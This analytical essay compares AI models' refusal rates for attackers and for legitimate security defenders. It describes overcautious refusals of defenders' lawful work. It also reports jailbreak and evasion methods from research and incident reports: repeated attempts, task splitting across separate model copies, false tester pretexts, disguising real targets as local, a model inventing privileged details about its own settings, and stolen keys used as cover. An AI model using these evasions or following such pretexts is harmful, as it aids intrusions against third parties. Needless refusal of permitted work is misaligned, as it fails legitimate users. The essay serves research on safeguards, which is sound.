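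Repeating an attack a few times can make it much more likely to succeed. In AISI's early tests in May 2024, four leading models gave harmful answers in 90 to 100 percent of cases when testers ran the same attack patterns five times, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Chatbots Highly Vulnerable to Jailbreaks, UK Researchers Find*. If the attempts were independent, a 37 percent chance of success on each would be enough to give a 90 percent chance of at least one success in five.

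In a larger set of tests, 22 models faced 1.8 million attempts and produced more than 62,000 harmful behaviours, according to Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute*. About 3.4 percent of attempts succeeded, though every model failed at least once. Reporting only the second result could give the impression that the models do whatever attackers want.

The effect of persistence on the comparison between attackers and ordinary users therefore depends on how *a* is defined. More attempts at the same odds don't change the share of attackers' individual requests that a model answers, but they raise the share of attackers who eventually get what they want. A model could refuse attackers 95 percent of the time and honest users 12 percent of the time, and most attackers who made 50 well-varied attempts would still succeed. OpenAI's tests of Astra against attackers that adapt over several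 turns account for this, because the model passes at a given number of attempts only if it withstands all of them.

Each failed attempt also gives the provider a chance to notice and ban the attacker. If the probability of a ban after each failure is *q*, the chance of succeeding before being banned is *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*q*). With *p* at 5 percent, an attacker who keeps trying succeeds before being banned about 72 percent of the time if *q* is 2 percent, and about 34 percent of the time if *q* is 10 percent. Bans can therefore stop a persistent attacker even when the model is no harder to fool, provided that the attacker can't just open another account.

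### Asking for something worse first

Jordan's main experiment tested a persuasion technique called door-in-the-face. A person makes an excessive request, is refused, and then asks for the smaller thing they wanted all along. In the original 1975 study with human subjects, the technique raised agreement from 16.7 to 50 percent.

For the AI version, Jordan wrote 60 small requests, each asking for a negative opinion about one institution of a certain type. The large request asked the model to rank every institution of that type, call the ranking objectively correct and insult anyone who disagreed. Nine models received each small request ten times on its own and ten times after the large one.

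| Model | Answered when asked directly | Answered after the large request |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 29.3% | 65.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5% | 32.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20.3% | 37.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| GPT-5 mini | 46.0% | 51.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 14.2% | 12.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.8% | 13.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.7% | 1.7% |

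The small changes for GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash could be due to chance. The other changes are large and go in opposite directions. Someone who had learned the technique on Claude Opus 5 would do worse using it on Gemini 3.1 Pro than asking directly. Starting with an innocent question on the same topic also lowered compliance on all nine models by an average of 17.8 points.

None of the 60 requests would help anyone commit a crime. Jordan also tried the technique on refused prompts from public test sets, most of which asked for something usable, such as instructions or code. No model became significantly more compliant, and Opus 5's compliance rate fell by 13.3 points. The experiment is therefore of little use to attackers. It is better evidence that the order of requests can change a refusal rate by tens of points, so a comparison of attackers and ordinary users would have to control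 for the earlier conversation.

Asking for less did remove refusals. Jordan rewrote 265 refused requests for usable material as requests to explain the same topic, and the models answered 263 of these every time. The explanations can help a defender who only needs to understand the topic, but they don't give an attacker working code.

Other persuasion techniques have done better. Jordan cites a study by Meincke and colleagues of 126,000 conversations, in which seven principles of human persuasion raised average compliance with objectionable requests from 35.3 to 51.3 percent. The most effective technique was to get the model to agree to something minor first, the reverse of door-in-the-face. On GPT-5 mini, this reduced the refusal rate from about two thirds to one third.

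### Splitting a task into steps

A similar calculation applies to task splitting. If a project has *n* steps and the model refuses each independently with probability *r*, the chance that it refuses none of them is (1 − *r*)^*n*.

| Refusal rate per step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99% | 95% | 82% |
| 1% | 90% | 61% | 13% |
| 5% | 60% | 8% | Under 0.1% |

By this measure, splitting works only if the steps look very innocent. The Iranian attacker in Anthropic's September report got answers to about one in ten openly malicious requests. At that rate, splitting a project into 50 steps would help only if the model refused fewer than about 4.5 percent of the steps.

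But one refusal rarely ends a project. If the attacker can reword each refused step once, and the second attempt is independent of the first, the chance of being stopped at any given step falls from 5 percent to 0.25 percent. The chance of finishing all 50 steps rises from 8 to 88 percent. Persistence and task splitting therefore work much better together than either does alone, and the agent software that GTG-1002 used could in principle do both automatically.

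The same formula applies to honest users. A defender who sends ten requests at the student competition's 12.2 percent refusal rate has a 73 percent chance of at least one refusal, and one who sends 50 is almost certain to get one.

A provider has to look at the steps together to stop task splitting. Suppose each of an attacker's requests looks only 0.2 standard deviations more suspicious than an honest user's, and the provider accepts false alarms on 5 percent of honest users. The provider would catch 7 percent of attackers by judging a single request. Averaging the scores of many requests reduces the random variation, so the provider would catch 41 percent with 50 requests and 88 percent with 200. These figures are invented, and they assume the provider can tell that the requests come from the same person.

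The best experimental support comes from a test of Anthropic's classifiers, in which reading requests and answers together roughly halved the rate of high-risk flaws, although the counts were small. The test covered harmful requests split up within a single conversation, whereas GTG-1002 sent its jobs to separate copies of Claude, which is harder to detect.

OpenAI has built a safeguard that combines warning signs across conversations, and has trained Astra to refuse a wider range of dual-use requests from accounts flagged as risky. It reports that Astra did much better than earlier models on conversations in which no single message revealed the user's intent. Those conversations were about self-harm and violence, so the result doesn't show how well the approach would detect a hacker's programming tasks that look routine.

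There is also little direct evidence on whether models refuse less when they work as agents. AISI's jailbreak of GPT-5.5 also worked in agent tasks lasting several turns, which shows that a jailbreak can carry over from chat to agent work. OpenAI found that Astra handled harmful agent tasks more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither result compares how often the same model refuses the same request in chat and as an agent.

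### Whether the answers are any use

An answer that gets past the safeguards may still be poor. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, with and without each of two jailbreaks that had bypassed the 2025 classifiers. The model answered 74.2 percent of the questions correctly without a jailbreak, 49 percent with the first jailbreak and 32.3 percent with the second. Guessing among four options would score 25 percent, so the first jailbreak removed about half of the model's advantage over guessing and the second removed about 85 percent.

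Cunningham and colleagues note that this agrees with two earlier studies, Souly and colleagues' *StrongREJECT* (2024) and Nikolić and colleagues' *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025). An attack success rate that counts every answer other than a refusal as a success will therefore overstate what attackers get.

Not all jailbreaks cause this loss, though. The universal jailbreaks in AISI's 2025 report extracted forbidden information with an accuracy close to that of a similar model without safeguards. According to Penligent's summary, the jailbreaks AISI found for GPT-5.6 also seemed to preserve the model's performance on public tests of hacking skill. One likely reason for the difference is that the two jailbreaks in Anthropic's test made the model piece together a scrambled request and disguise its answer, which takes up some of its ability. The model doesn't have to do this extra work when an attacker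 gives a false story about the purpose of the work or asks for one harmless-looking step.

AISI also keeps looking until it has an attack that gives accurate answers, as a serious attacker would. The average jailbreak may make a model's answers much worse, but a persistent attacker can discard those jailbreaks and reuse the ones that leave the answers intact. It's less clear whether the jailbreak caused the false findings that GTG-1002 had to weed out, or whether Claude would have made the same mistakes for an honest tester.

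## Experiments on who is asking and on system prompts

The experiments described so far changed the request or the conversation around it. Other researchers have kept the request the same and changed what the model reads about the person asking, which is closer to the comparison needed to test the original complaint. However, most of the people in these experiments are invented, and few of the requests relate to hacking.

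### Invented users in 2024

Ghandeharioun, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Who's asking?*, gave Llama 2 13B, an open model from Meta, 100 requests, about nine in ten of them harmful. They tried each request with about 100 different opening sentences in which the user claimed to be, for example, curious, altruistic, selfish or a lawbreaker. With no description, the model answered 39 percent of the requests. Most of the bad traits lowered that rate. Of the good traits, which included being altruistic and law-abiding, only curiosity raised it significantly.

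The researchers suspected that the model was sceptical of people who praise themselves. It may also have been reacting to unusual input, since people rarely introduce themselves at such length, and the descriptions tended to increase refusals of harmless requests too. The scoring was also weak, because an answer counted if the model merely showed willingness to help, and human raters agreed only moderately on which answers qualified.

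Ghandeharioun and colleagues got a larger effect when they pushed the model's internal activations away from the pattern for a selfish user, which raised the answer rate to 52 percent. A chat user can't do this, but the result suggests that what a model infers about someone can affect refusal even when the person's own claims don't.

Li, Chen and Saphra (*ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans*, 2024) sent GPT-3.5 more than 225,000 requests, each preceded by a short user biography written by ChatGPT. The model refused requests for conservative arguments 44 percent of the time when the user was a conservative and 76 percent when the user was a liberal. It refused requests for liberal arguments 68 percent of the time for conservatives and 40 percent for liberals. Fans of the Los Angeles Chargers, an American football team, got more refusals than Philadelphia Eagles fans in every category.

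The user's politics did not significantly affect how often the model refused requests for restricted information, such as how people cheat on tests, which are the type most relevant here. Women, Asian-Americans and younger users were refused more often. But each group had only five biographies, and two sets written for the same ethnic group could also differ significantly on these requests, so some of the demographic differences may be due to the particular biographies. Li and colleagues also kept only requests that the model refused for some users and not others, so their figures exaggerate how much identity matters for requests in general.

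*LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024) tested three models on ordinary multiple-choice questions about science and common misconceptions. Claude Opus refused 3.61 percent of the questions when given no information about the user, and almost 11 percent when the user was a less educated non-native speaker of English. The researchers judged about 44 percent of its refusals to less educated users to be condescending or mocking. GPT-4 and Llama 3 8B showed no such rise in refusals, but all three models answered the questions about misconceptions less accurately for less educated users.

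All of these models are long out of date, and no one seems to have rerun the experiments on current ones. Newer experiments have mostly tested claims about the user's job, which are closer to what attackers and penetration testers say about themselves.

### Claims about the user's job

Kucherenko, Brouchoud and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More*, studied four small open models that a court or law firm could run on its own computers. They sent the models 1,000 harmless but alarming-sounding requests from OR-Bench, once alone and once after a sentence in which the user claimed to be a defence lawyer or legal counsel at a national supreme court.

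Both claims significantly increased refusals in Llama 3.1, Gemma 4 and Apertus, a Swiss model. The increases ranged from twofold to twentyfold, and on average the supreme court claim caused more refusals than the defence lawyer claim. With Gemma and Apertus, even a blunt instruction to ignore the usual restrictions caused fewer refusals than the legal claims. But Qwen 3 refused only 21 of the 1,000 requests without a claim, and adding a claim made little difference.

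The researchers then used 1,652 paragraphs from real criminal judgments of the Swiss Federal Supreme Court. Llama refused to process 18.8 percent of the English versions without a claim and 69 percent with the supreme-court claim. In German, the refusal rate rose only from 25.6 to 28.5 percent. Gemma refused almost nothing with or without the claim, so the effect it had shown on the invented requests disappeared.

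This is better evidence than the student competition that a claim can itself cause refusals, because the requests stayed the same. It is less clear whether *authority* causes them, because Kucherenko and colleagues didn't test an irrelevant introduction, such as "I'm a gardener". Any mention of law, or any introduction at all, might have had some of the same effect. Ghandeharioun and colleagues did include such a control, a user who prefers coffee to tea.

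### What changes when the system prompt changes

A deployer can use the system prompt to describe the user or set rules. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) compared five versions of the system prompt using 36 requests about protein design. A third of the requests concerned ordinary human proteins, and the rest concerned proteins from dangerous organisms, including toxins. The researchers sent each request five times, so each figure in the table is based on 180 answers.

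| System prompt | Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | DeepSeek R1 | Mistral Large 3 | Amazon Nova Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.4% | 80.6% | 15.0% | 0% | 0% |
| General research assistant | 97.2% | 80.6% | 0% | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| Senior researcher who uses judgement about risks | 97.2% | 83.3% | 7.8% | 0% | 0% |
| The user is a credentialed researcher | 100% | 87.2% | 4.4% | 0% | 0% |
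| Refuse when in doubt | 100% | 80.6% | 31.1% | 35.6% | 86.7% |

The second row comes from the paper's main experiment, which used a partly different panel of AI judges, so small differences between it and the other rows may be due to the judges.

Vouching for the user didn't reduce Claude's refusals. On the harmless requests, Sonnet 4.6 refused in 25 of 60 answers (41.7 percent) with no system prompt and in 37 of 60 (61.7 percent) when the prompt described a credentialed researcher. The confidence intervals for these two figures overlap in the paper's table (30.1 to 54.3 percent and 49.0 to 72.9 percent), although Weidener and colleagues write that they don't. Each set of 60 answers came from only 12 requests, so the true uncertainty is wider than these intervals.

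A filter in Anthropic's API produced most of Claude's refusals in this experiment, before the model wrote any reply. That probably explains why the system prompt had so little effect on the overall rates. Both Claude models refused every request about a dangerous organism under all five prompts.

Jordan points out that benchmarks often combine these blocks and the model's own refusals into one rate. Jordan also claims that only the model's own refusals can respond to the conversation, which is too strong for Anthropic's newer classifiers because they process more than the request. Jordan's account also leaves open which layer produced Sonnet's extra refusals.

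The other models responded more to the system prompt, but not very precisely. When told to refuse if in doubt, Nova Pro refused 156 of 180 requests. Only 120 of the 180 concerned dangerous organisms, so it must have refused at least 36 of the 60 harmless ones. Mistral, given the same instruction, refused 64 in total, so it answered at least 56 of the requests about dangerous organisms.

*System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) describes the same problem more generally. In the threshold model used earlier, a system prompt mostly moves the threshold and does less to help the model separate harmful requests from harmless ones. Sonnet even got worse at separating them when the prompt vouched for the user. The gap between its refusal rates for the most dangerous proteins and for harmless ones shrank from 58 percentage points to 38.

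Nobody seems to have published a test that gives a model the same hacking requests under a general system prompt and under one that sets it up as a security tool. Campbell and colleagues suspect that telling an agent it is authorised to analyse threats may increase refusals, but their data contained no such system prompts.

*The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (2026) is the nearest experiment, but it measured recall, the share of the things an AI agent should catch that it does catch, rather than refusals. A security-oriented system prompt raised recall by an average of 32 points on Gemini 3 Flash, while security-oriented wording from the user raised it by only 0.9 points. The second average is misleading because the user's wording raised recall by 14.6 points under a neutral system prompt but lowered it by 12.8 under the security prompt. If refusals behave similarly, the same wording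 could help or hurt an attacker depending on the product's system prompt.

### The ranking of provider, deployer and user

OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution set out how the two companies' models should behave. When instructions conflict, both documents put the provider's rules first, then the deployer's system prompt, then the user's messages. A deployer can narrow what a model does, for example by limiting it to questions about cooking, and can loosen some of its default caution where the product requires it. A deployer can't lift prohibitions that the provider treats as absolute, such as the one on helping with biological weapons. Anthropic's constitution also allows a deployer to have Claude trust users more than it normally would, but no more than it trusts the deployer.

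An attacker who builds agent software also writes the system prompt, which puts the attacker in the deployer's place in this ranking, below only the provider. A model that followed the ranking perfectly would give the attacker's instructions more weight than the same words typed into someone else's chatbot. This may be one advantage that attackers with their own software have over a penetration tester using a company's chat window, although the tester's employer could also set up API access.

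*IH-Benchmark* (2026) says researchers can treat a jailbreak as a failure of the instruction ranking when it gets a model to act against a higher-priority instruction. A false claim is harder to classify, because "I'm a penetration tester" is a factual claim, not an instruction. The ranking determines which instruction takes priority, but the model must still judge whether a claim is true, except that a deployer can vouch for its users. By that logic, the system prompt about a credentialed researcher should have made Sonnet more helpful on harmless requests, but it apparently made Sonnet less helpful.

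Models don't reliably follow the ranking even on trivial matters. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) gave eight open models conflicting instructions from the system prompt and the user. Some models favoured the system prompt, some favoured the user, and for others it made no difference where an instruction appeared. Within the Gemma 4 family, larger models gave the system prompt more weight. Llama 3.1 8B usually followed the user, and the researchers could predict from its internal activations which instruction it would follow.

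All 41 conflicts in that benchmark concerned formatting, wording or style, because a simple program can check whether a model has followed such instructions. The paper leaves open whether the results apply to conflicts about safety. The results also don't show how well the large commercial models follow the ranking, and those for Gemma 4 suggest that a model's size may matter.

### Why claims of authority seem to help attackers and hurt defenders

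In the providers' case reports, attackers who falsely claimed to be security testers or contestants got help. In Scale AI's data, models refused 21.8 percent of prompts in which students truthfully mentioned their authorisation, compared with 11.6 percent of prompts that didn't mention it. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the models still answered 78 percent of the prompts that mentioned authorisation. The attackers could have got help even if their claims made refusal more likely.

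Both findings started from requests that models had already refused, which also widens the gap between them. The attacker added the story about a hacking contest after Gemini refused, while the rewriting test by Campbell and colleagues removed claims from refused prompts. A refused request cannot do worse on its next attempt. So even if claims made no difference and the models only varied from one attempt to the next, the first comparison would have shown that adding claims increases compliance, and the second that removing them does.

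Attackers can also try several stories, and a case report would probably describe the one that worked. The students had no reason to vary their claims, because the claims were true.

Differences between models must explain some of the contrast. The students used models from 2024, while the reported attackers used later versions of Claude and Gemini. The small models in the legal study also differed widely in how they responded to the same sentence. Scale AI's figures for authorisation pool three chatbots with very different refusal rates, and each prompt apparently went to only one of them. If the students who used Claude mentioned their authorisation more often than those who used Llama, the pooled figures would show an effect even if claiming authorisation made no difference.

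The most dramatic figure, the 50 percent refusal rate for claims combined with attack vocabulary, could be due to chance because it is based on so few prompts. Chance is a poor explanation for the results from the four small legal models, because each was tested on 1,000 requests and three showed increases too large to dismiss.

A claim may also work better when the rest of a long session supports it. GTG-1002 built its pose as a security firm into software that ran whole operations, whereas a student might only have typed "blue team" in a single message. *Same Request, Different Boundary* (Yang, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tested how much earlier conversation matters. It put 150 real questions from Security Stack Exchange, a public question-and-answer site, to eight models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

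Fifty of the questions were ambiguous, which gave 400 question-model pairs. The models complied in 75.3 percent of these when asked directly. When the researchers inserted an invented history in which the model had already accepted the same request, compliance rose to 81 percent. An invented history of refusal lowered it to 57.8 percent. The models also complied more often after accepting an unrelated task than after refusing one, in 108 of 160 answers compared with 67.

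A history of acceptance raised compliance modestly, by just under 6 percentage points over asking directly, and the gain varied when the researchers repeated the test on a smaller set. A long session also didn't always help. In another condition, compliance fell from 74.2 to 57.2 percent when the conversation worked through an explanation, a feasibility check and a limited demonstration before asking for another version. Some of the new refusals mentioned the earlier dialogue, which still contained the original request. GTG-1002 avoided this by using separate copies of Claude.

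In one of the questions, the user asked how to make password-guessing attempts appear to come from several places, and said the target was their own website. Yang and colleagues' three security experts still decided that a model should refuse. MiniMax M2.5 refused when asked directly but complied after an invented history of acceptance, although the claim of ownership was the same both times.

Whether a model complies may depend more on the setting of a task than on anything the user says. *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents* (Jones, Dziemian and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who told Claude Code that they were a Wikipedia security engineer and asked it to test the site's login. Claude Code refused because it couldn't verify the claim. It agreed, without any claim from the user, to attack a server with a local address, one that appears to be on the user's own computer.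 An attacker can make a real target look local, so that the address serves as an unstated pretext.

Jones and colleagues also tested eight models as agents on websites with deliberate weaknesses. On a crude mock-up shown under a real organisation's web address, Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused every time and Opus 4.5 refused 85 percent of the time. On more convincing tests built around real government, healthcare, power and transport sites, neither refused once. Six of the eight models refused 5 percent of the time or less, while GPT-5.2 refused most often, at 62 percent. The researchers attribute this to the models' tendency to judge a target by its address without investigating what it really is.

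The experiment gave these agents no false story about who was asking, so it can't show that pretexts work better in long sessions. But several models attacked fairly realistic targets without any pretext, which makes the absence of refusals in the GTG-1002 report less surprising.

Selection is probably the main explanation, because it would produce much of the pattern even if attackers' and defenders' claims had the same effect. The session may also contribute, particularly when the software hides the alarming parts of the project. How much it contributes is unknown, because the experiments on sessions changed the history or the target but left out the claim.

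### Real attackers and real credentials

No experiment has yet put the same harmful and harmless security requests to a current commercial model with and without a claim that the user is a tester. Kucherenko and colleagues used only harmless requests, so their results show how such a claim can work against an honest user, but not whether it might help an attacker. The 2024 experiment with harmful requests described the user's character traits and used a model that few people would now choose.

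Researchers also wrote most of the identities themselves, often as a single sentence or a short, stilted biography. An experiment that uses one fixed sentence for everybody doesn't capture how real users gradually reveal their work through the files they share, the mistakes they make and the questions they ask next, or how real attackers revise a story that fails.

Researchers disagree about whether a user's identity should matter. Ghandeharioun and colleagues argue that a model's decision on a dangerous request should not depend on the user's attributes, while Campbell and colleagues want models to take authorisation into account, as security teams do. These positions are closer than they look, because a signed contract to test a network differs from a trait that a model has guessed.

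A sentence in a chat can't replace that contract, because attackers could copy any wording that models learned to trust. *Trust Me, I'm Your Developer* (2026) contrasts this with conventional software, which checks a login or cryptographic credential outside the text. In its experiment, a model accepted a user's claim to be its developer and reported supposedly privileged details about its own settings. At least some of the details were invented, since the model described cloud servers running Linux but was running on a Windows computer. The user had gained no real access.

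None of these experiments included an identity checked by the provider, which would be a different kind of evidence. Even the "credentialed" researcher in the protein-design test was only described in a sentence of the system prompt.

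## Provider documents on access routes and their safeguards

Anthropic and OpenAI both run verified access programmes for security work, so two people who type the same words can get different answers even if neither has persuaded the model of anything. The answer can also depend on the product, because both companies sell their models through chat apps, coding tools, the API and other firms' cloud platforms. But access routes can explain why models may comply with attackers more often only if attackers use the less restricted routes more often than honest users do.

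### Whether the API is unfiltered

The API has a filter, although people commonly believe it is "unfiltered" and lacks the chat app's safeguards. In the protein-design experiment, Claude Opus 4.7 refused 94 percent of requests with no system prompt, mostly because of this filter. The API does lack the chat app's system prompt, which developers replace with their own or leave out. But that prompt probably isn't much of a barrier to hacking, since Anthropic publishes its system prompts and doesn't try to stop people from extracting them.

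Cybersecurity filters apply to API customers as well as to people who use the chat app. According to Anthropic's help page *Cyber Verification Program*, both API customers and people who pay for the chat app can apply for looser safeguards if Claude blocks their security work. In July, Anthropic was blocking prohibited use, such as writing ransomware, and high-risk dual use on its Opus and Sonnet models. Customers could use the ordinary application to unlock only high-risk dual use. OpenAI also applies its standard safeguards to API customers who don't have approval.

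Coding tools have filters as well. In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton (2026) described asking Claude Code to find interesting patterns in some new options for git hooks, which are scripts that run automatically when programmers save or share code. Claude Code replied with an "API Error" and a notice that the request had triggered cybersecurity restrictions. We can't tell from a single block how often this happens, but using a programming tool didn't avoid the filter in this case.

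For approved customers, OpenAI's API has sometimes been looser by default than the app for Codex, its coding tool. In the app, the switch for reduced refusals is off until the user turns it on. With models before GPT-6.1 Terra, an API request that didn't specify a safeguard level got the loosest one the customer qualified for. OpenAI ended that default with Terra, and it keeps standard safeguards on every Terra request sent through Chat Completions, one of its API interfaces, even if the customer has approval. An approved engineer could therefore get an answer in one program and a refusal in another.

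Providers also monitor API use, and some of the banned accounts that Guru and colleagues studied belonged to API users. Monitoring is weaker where the provider sees or keeps less data. Some business customers have "zero data retention", meaning the provider doesn't store their requests and answers. Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service that rents out AI models, doesn't yet support human review of automated safety flags. On one of Google's cloud platforms, customers in Anthropic's programme must turn on data sharing with Anthropic for each model they use, which suggests that Anthropic otherwise sees less data there.

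Weaker monitoring doesn't make a model more likely to answer a particular request, but it could help a persistent attacker by making a ban less likely. Both companies have responded by limiting relaxed safeguards on these routes:

- In April 2026, Anthropic's *Cyber Use Case* form excluded organisations with zero data retention from the programme. Anthropic now admits those that have an exemption from its retention rules for Fable or Mythos models. On Bedrock, it currently admits nobody else.
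- OpenAI may restrict its more permissive models for customers with zero data retention, especially on third-party platforms where it knows less about the user and the purpose, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*.

Neither company's help pages on verified access give refusal rates by route, so it isn't clear whether an unapproved request is as likely to be refused in the chat app as through the API. Anthropic also doesn't say on its page whether its classifiers have the same settings on every cloud platform, or whether Amazon, Google and Microsoft add their own filters.

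### One model with two sets of safeguards

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are a clear example of a company selling one model under different rules. Fortune (2026) described Mythos 5 as a version of Fable 5 without some of the safeguards. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public but offered Mythos 5 only to invited institutions through Project Glasswing, a programme for securing critical software. About 200 firms had access to Mythos through the project in June.

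When Fable 5 launched, a request that triggered its cybersecurity or biology classifiers went to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which had its own safeguards, including the block on high-risk dual use. A penetration tester who asked Fable 5 for exploit code could be blocked twice, first by Fable's classifier and then by Opus's. Switching models probably helped more with low-risk requests that Fable 5 blocked only because of its wide safety margin. Someone with access to Mythos 5 could send the same request for exploit code and get an answer from the model that Fable's safeguards kept the tester from using.

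The choice of model also affects how to interpret the complaints about Fable 5. In its September report, Anthropic found no hacking on Fable or Mythos models, and the attackers had used Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. Comparing their successes with defenders' refusals on Fable 5 means comparing different products, which would make attackers look favoured even if every product treated both groups alike. Attackers may have avoided Fable 5 because of its safeguards, but it was also on sale for only about two of the nine months the report covers.

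Anthropic has since found a way to give defenders some of Mythos 5's abilities without loosening the limits on what the model will do for them. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that direct access carries the greatest risk, because it lets a malicious user try to steer the model. Anthropic's Claude Security product uses Mythos 5 to scan a customer's code and returns a list of flaws with suggested fixes. The customer can't ask the model to write an exploit. Defenders who use the product may get good results from Mythos 5 without ever sending it a request it could refuse.

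### Who can get verified access

Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) called the two companies' approach "selective access" and pointed out that they now help decide which defenders get the most advanced tools. OpenAI started its programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026 and added more tiers in April. The programme is now part of Daybreak, a set of security products. Anthropic introduced its Cyber Verification Program in the spring with Claude Opus 4.7 and divided it into three tiers in October. Members of Glasswing move to the highest tier, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026).

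| Tier | Open to | Intended work |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming vulnerabilities |
| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Penetration testing, exploit development |
| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | Testing critical systems such as power grids |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Incident response, malware analysis, checking patches |
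| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Organisations | Penetration testing, exploit development |

The lower tiers are fairly easy to apply for. An independent researcher applying for Defense Access needs a paid Claude plan, a government photo ID and a description of their security work, and may have to take a selfie. Anthropic aims to decide within two days. OpenAI asks individuals for a paid plan, an identity check and a physical security key.

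Red Team Access is much harder to get. A testing firm can qualify with a recognised accreditation or a recent credit for finding a software flaw. Without either, it must have been registered for at least a year, employ two testers with offensive security certificates and supply evidence of recent work. Applicants must also confirm that they run background checks and control the devices their staff use. Anthropic aims to decide within two weeks, but says high demand is slowing reviews.

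A freelance tester who hasn't set up a company can't normally apply for either provider's offensive tier. Even a firm with Red Team Access needs a second approval from Anthropic before it can use Claude on client work, which is most of what a penetration-testing firm does. An October version of the *Cyber Verification Program* added that Anthropic is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. Some people doing lawful work will therefore keep getting refusals no matter how well they explain themselves.

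### What approval changes

Anthropic prohibits some activities in every tier, including mass destruction of data, attacks that knock services offline, extortion and election interference. It also prohibits any request with a stated malicious intent. Its safeguards on other subjects, such as biology, don't change. Both companies warn that approved users may still get refusals for permitted work.

Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's lower tier, reduces refusals on some models, such as GPT-6 Sol, but the newer GPT-6.2 Astra keeps its standard safeguards unless the customer has Daybreak Red. Individuals can't normally apply for Red, so an independent researcher with Blue still faces the standard safeguards on Astra.

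An internal OpenAI test suggests how much the access tier can affect whether a model completes requests for offensive work, such as bypassing a login or linking several exploits together. Shivam (2026) reports in *OpenAI expands Daybreak with GPT-5.6-Cyber model as AI cyber breaches surge* that GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5 percent of these requests with standard safeguards and 2 percent through Daybreak Blue. GPT-5.5-Cyber, a model built for security work, completed 57.3 percent through Daybreak Red. Its successor, GPT-5.6-Cyber, completed 95 percent.

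Verification for the lower tier made almost no difference to these requests, which is unsurprising because OpenAI designed Blue for defensive work. The large increase came from a change of both model and permission. OpenAI had trained GPT-5.6-Cyber specifically for security tasks, so some of the increase may come from greater skill.

These figures also show why an average for "penetration testers" could be misleading. Suppose that attackers get answers to 10 percent of their offensive requests by disguising them, while testers get answers to 1.5 percent without approval and 95 percent with it. If everyone sends the same number of requests, testers as a group get a larger share answered than attackers once slightly more than 9 percent of testers have approval. But the roughly 90 percent without approval would still be refused more often than the attackers, and could reasonably complain.

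OpenAI reports thousands of defenders across 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces. We can't calculate an approval rate without the number of applicants, and Anthropic's help page gives no count. We also don't know what share of all security professionals either programme covers.

Approval also doesn't take effect everywhere at once. The table shows how approved users get relaxed safeguards on each route.

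| Route | How an approved user gets relaxed safeguards |
|---|---|
| Claude, free plan | Not available |
| Claude, individual and Team plans | Automatic, Defense Access only |
| Claude Enterprise | An administrator assigns the tier to a role |
| Claude API | An administrator assigns the tier to a workspace |
| Claude on Google's and Microsoft's clouds | The customer links its cloud account and turns on the tier |
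| Codex app | A switch that starts in the off position |
| OpenAI's Responses API | A setting in the request; automatic with some earlier models |
| OpenAI's Chat Completions, with GPT-6.1 Terra | Not available |

Anthropic's *Assign a program to workspaces in Claude Console* explains that relaxed safeguards apply only in workspaces an administrator has chosen. Two colleagues at an approved company could therefore send the same request through the same API and get different results. If one of them posted about being refused, readers could not tell that a workspace setting had caused it.

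Verification may not keep every attacker out. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* form says the identity checks are "not expected to prevent all potential misuse". Bug bounty hunters can apply for Anthropic's Defense Access, and one ShinyHunters affiliate claimed to have earned bounties. Such a person could have a convincing record of security work, but they would have to link it to a real identity.

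### Stolen API keys

Attackers can avoid applying for access by using someone else's. Anthropic's September report describes a trade in stolen API keys and login sessions. Criminals find keys that customers accidentally left in public code, phone apps and websites, or steal them with malware that poses as tools such as Claude Code. Brokers sell access to resellers, who replace each key when its usage runs out. Anthropic stresses that the keys in the hacking cases it describes came from its customers, not from its own systems.

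The French-speaking hacktivist who attacked political and media targets ran the campaign for a month entirely on stolen keys. The hacktivist wrote a program that searched public software packages for keys and checked which ones worked. A second component spread requests across those keys so the traffic blended in with the rightful owners' own.

ShinyHunters affiliates took AI keys from several of the companies they broke into. One attacker used a victim's key for about three weeks while breaking into a French retail chain and probing an identity service.

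The Russian-speaking criminal who wanted an unreleased Claude model planted malicious instructions in an AI vendor's automated testing system, which then exposed the vendor's keys for several providers' models to the attacker. The attacker switched to those keys to continue the attacks and tried more than a dozen ways to reach the unreleased model, all of which failed.

According to Anthropic, stolen keys give attackers something to sell, computing power that someone else pays for, and cover, because the activity appears to come from the key's owner. Anthropic doesn't claim that stolen keys reduce refusals, and none of these cases compares the same request made with a stolen key and from the attacker's own account. Cover might delay a ban, which would give the attacker more time to retry refused requests. The month and the three weeks are consistent with that, but Anthropic doesn't report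 how long similar attackers lasted on their own accounts.

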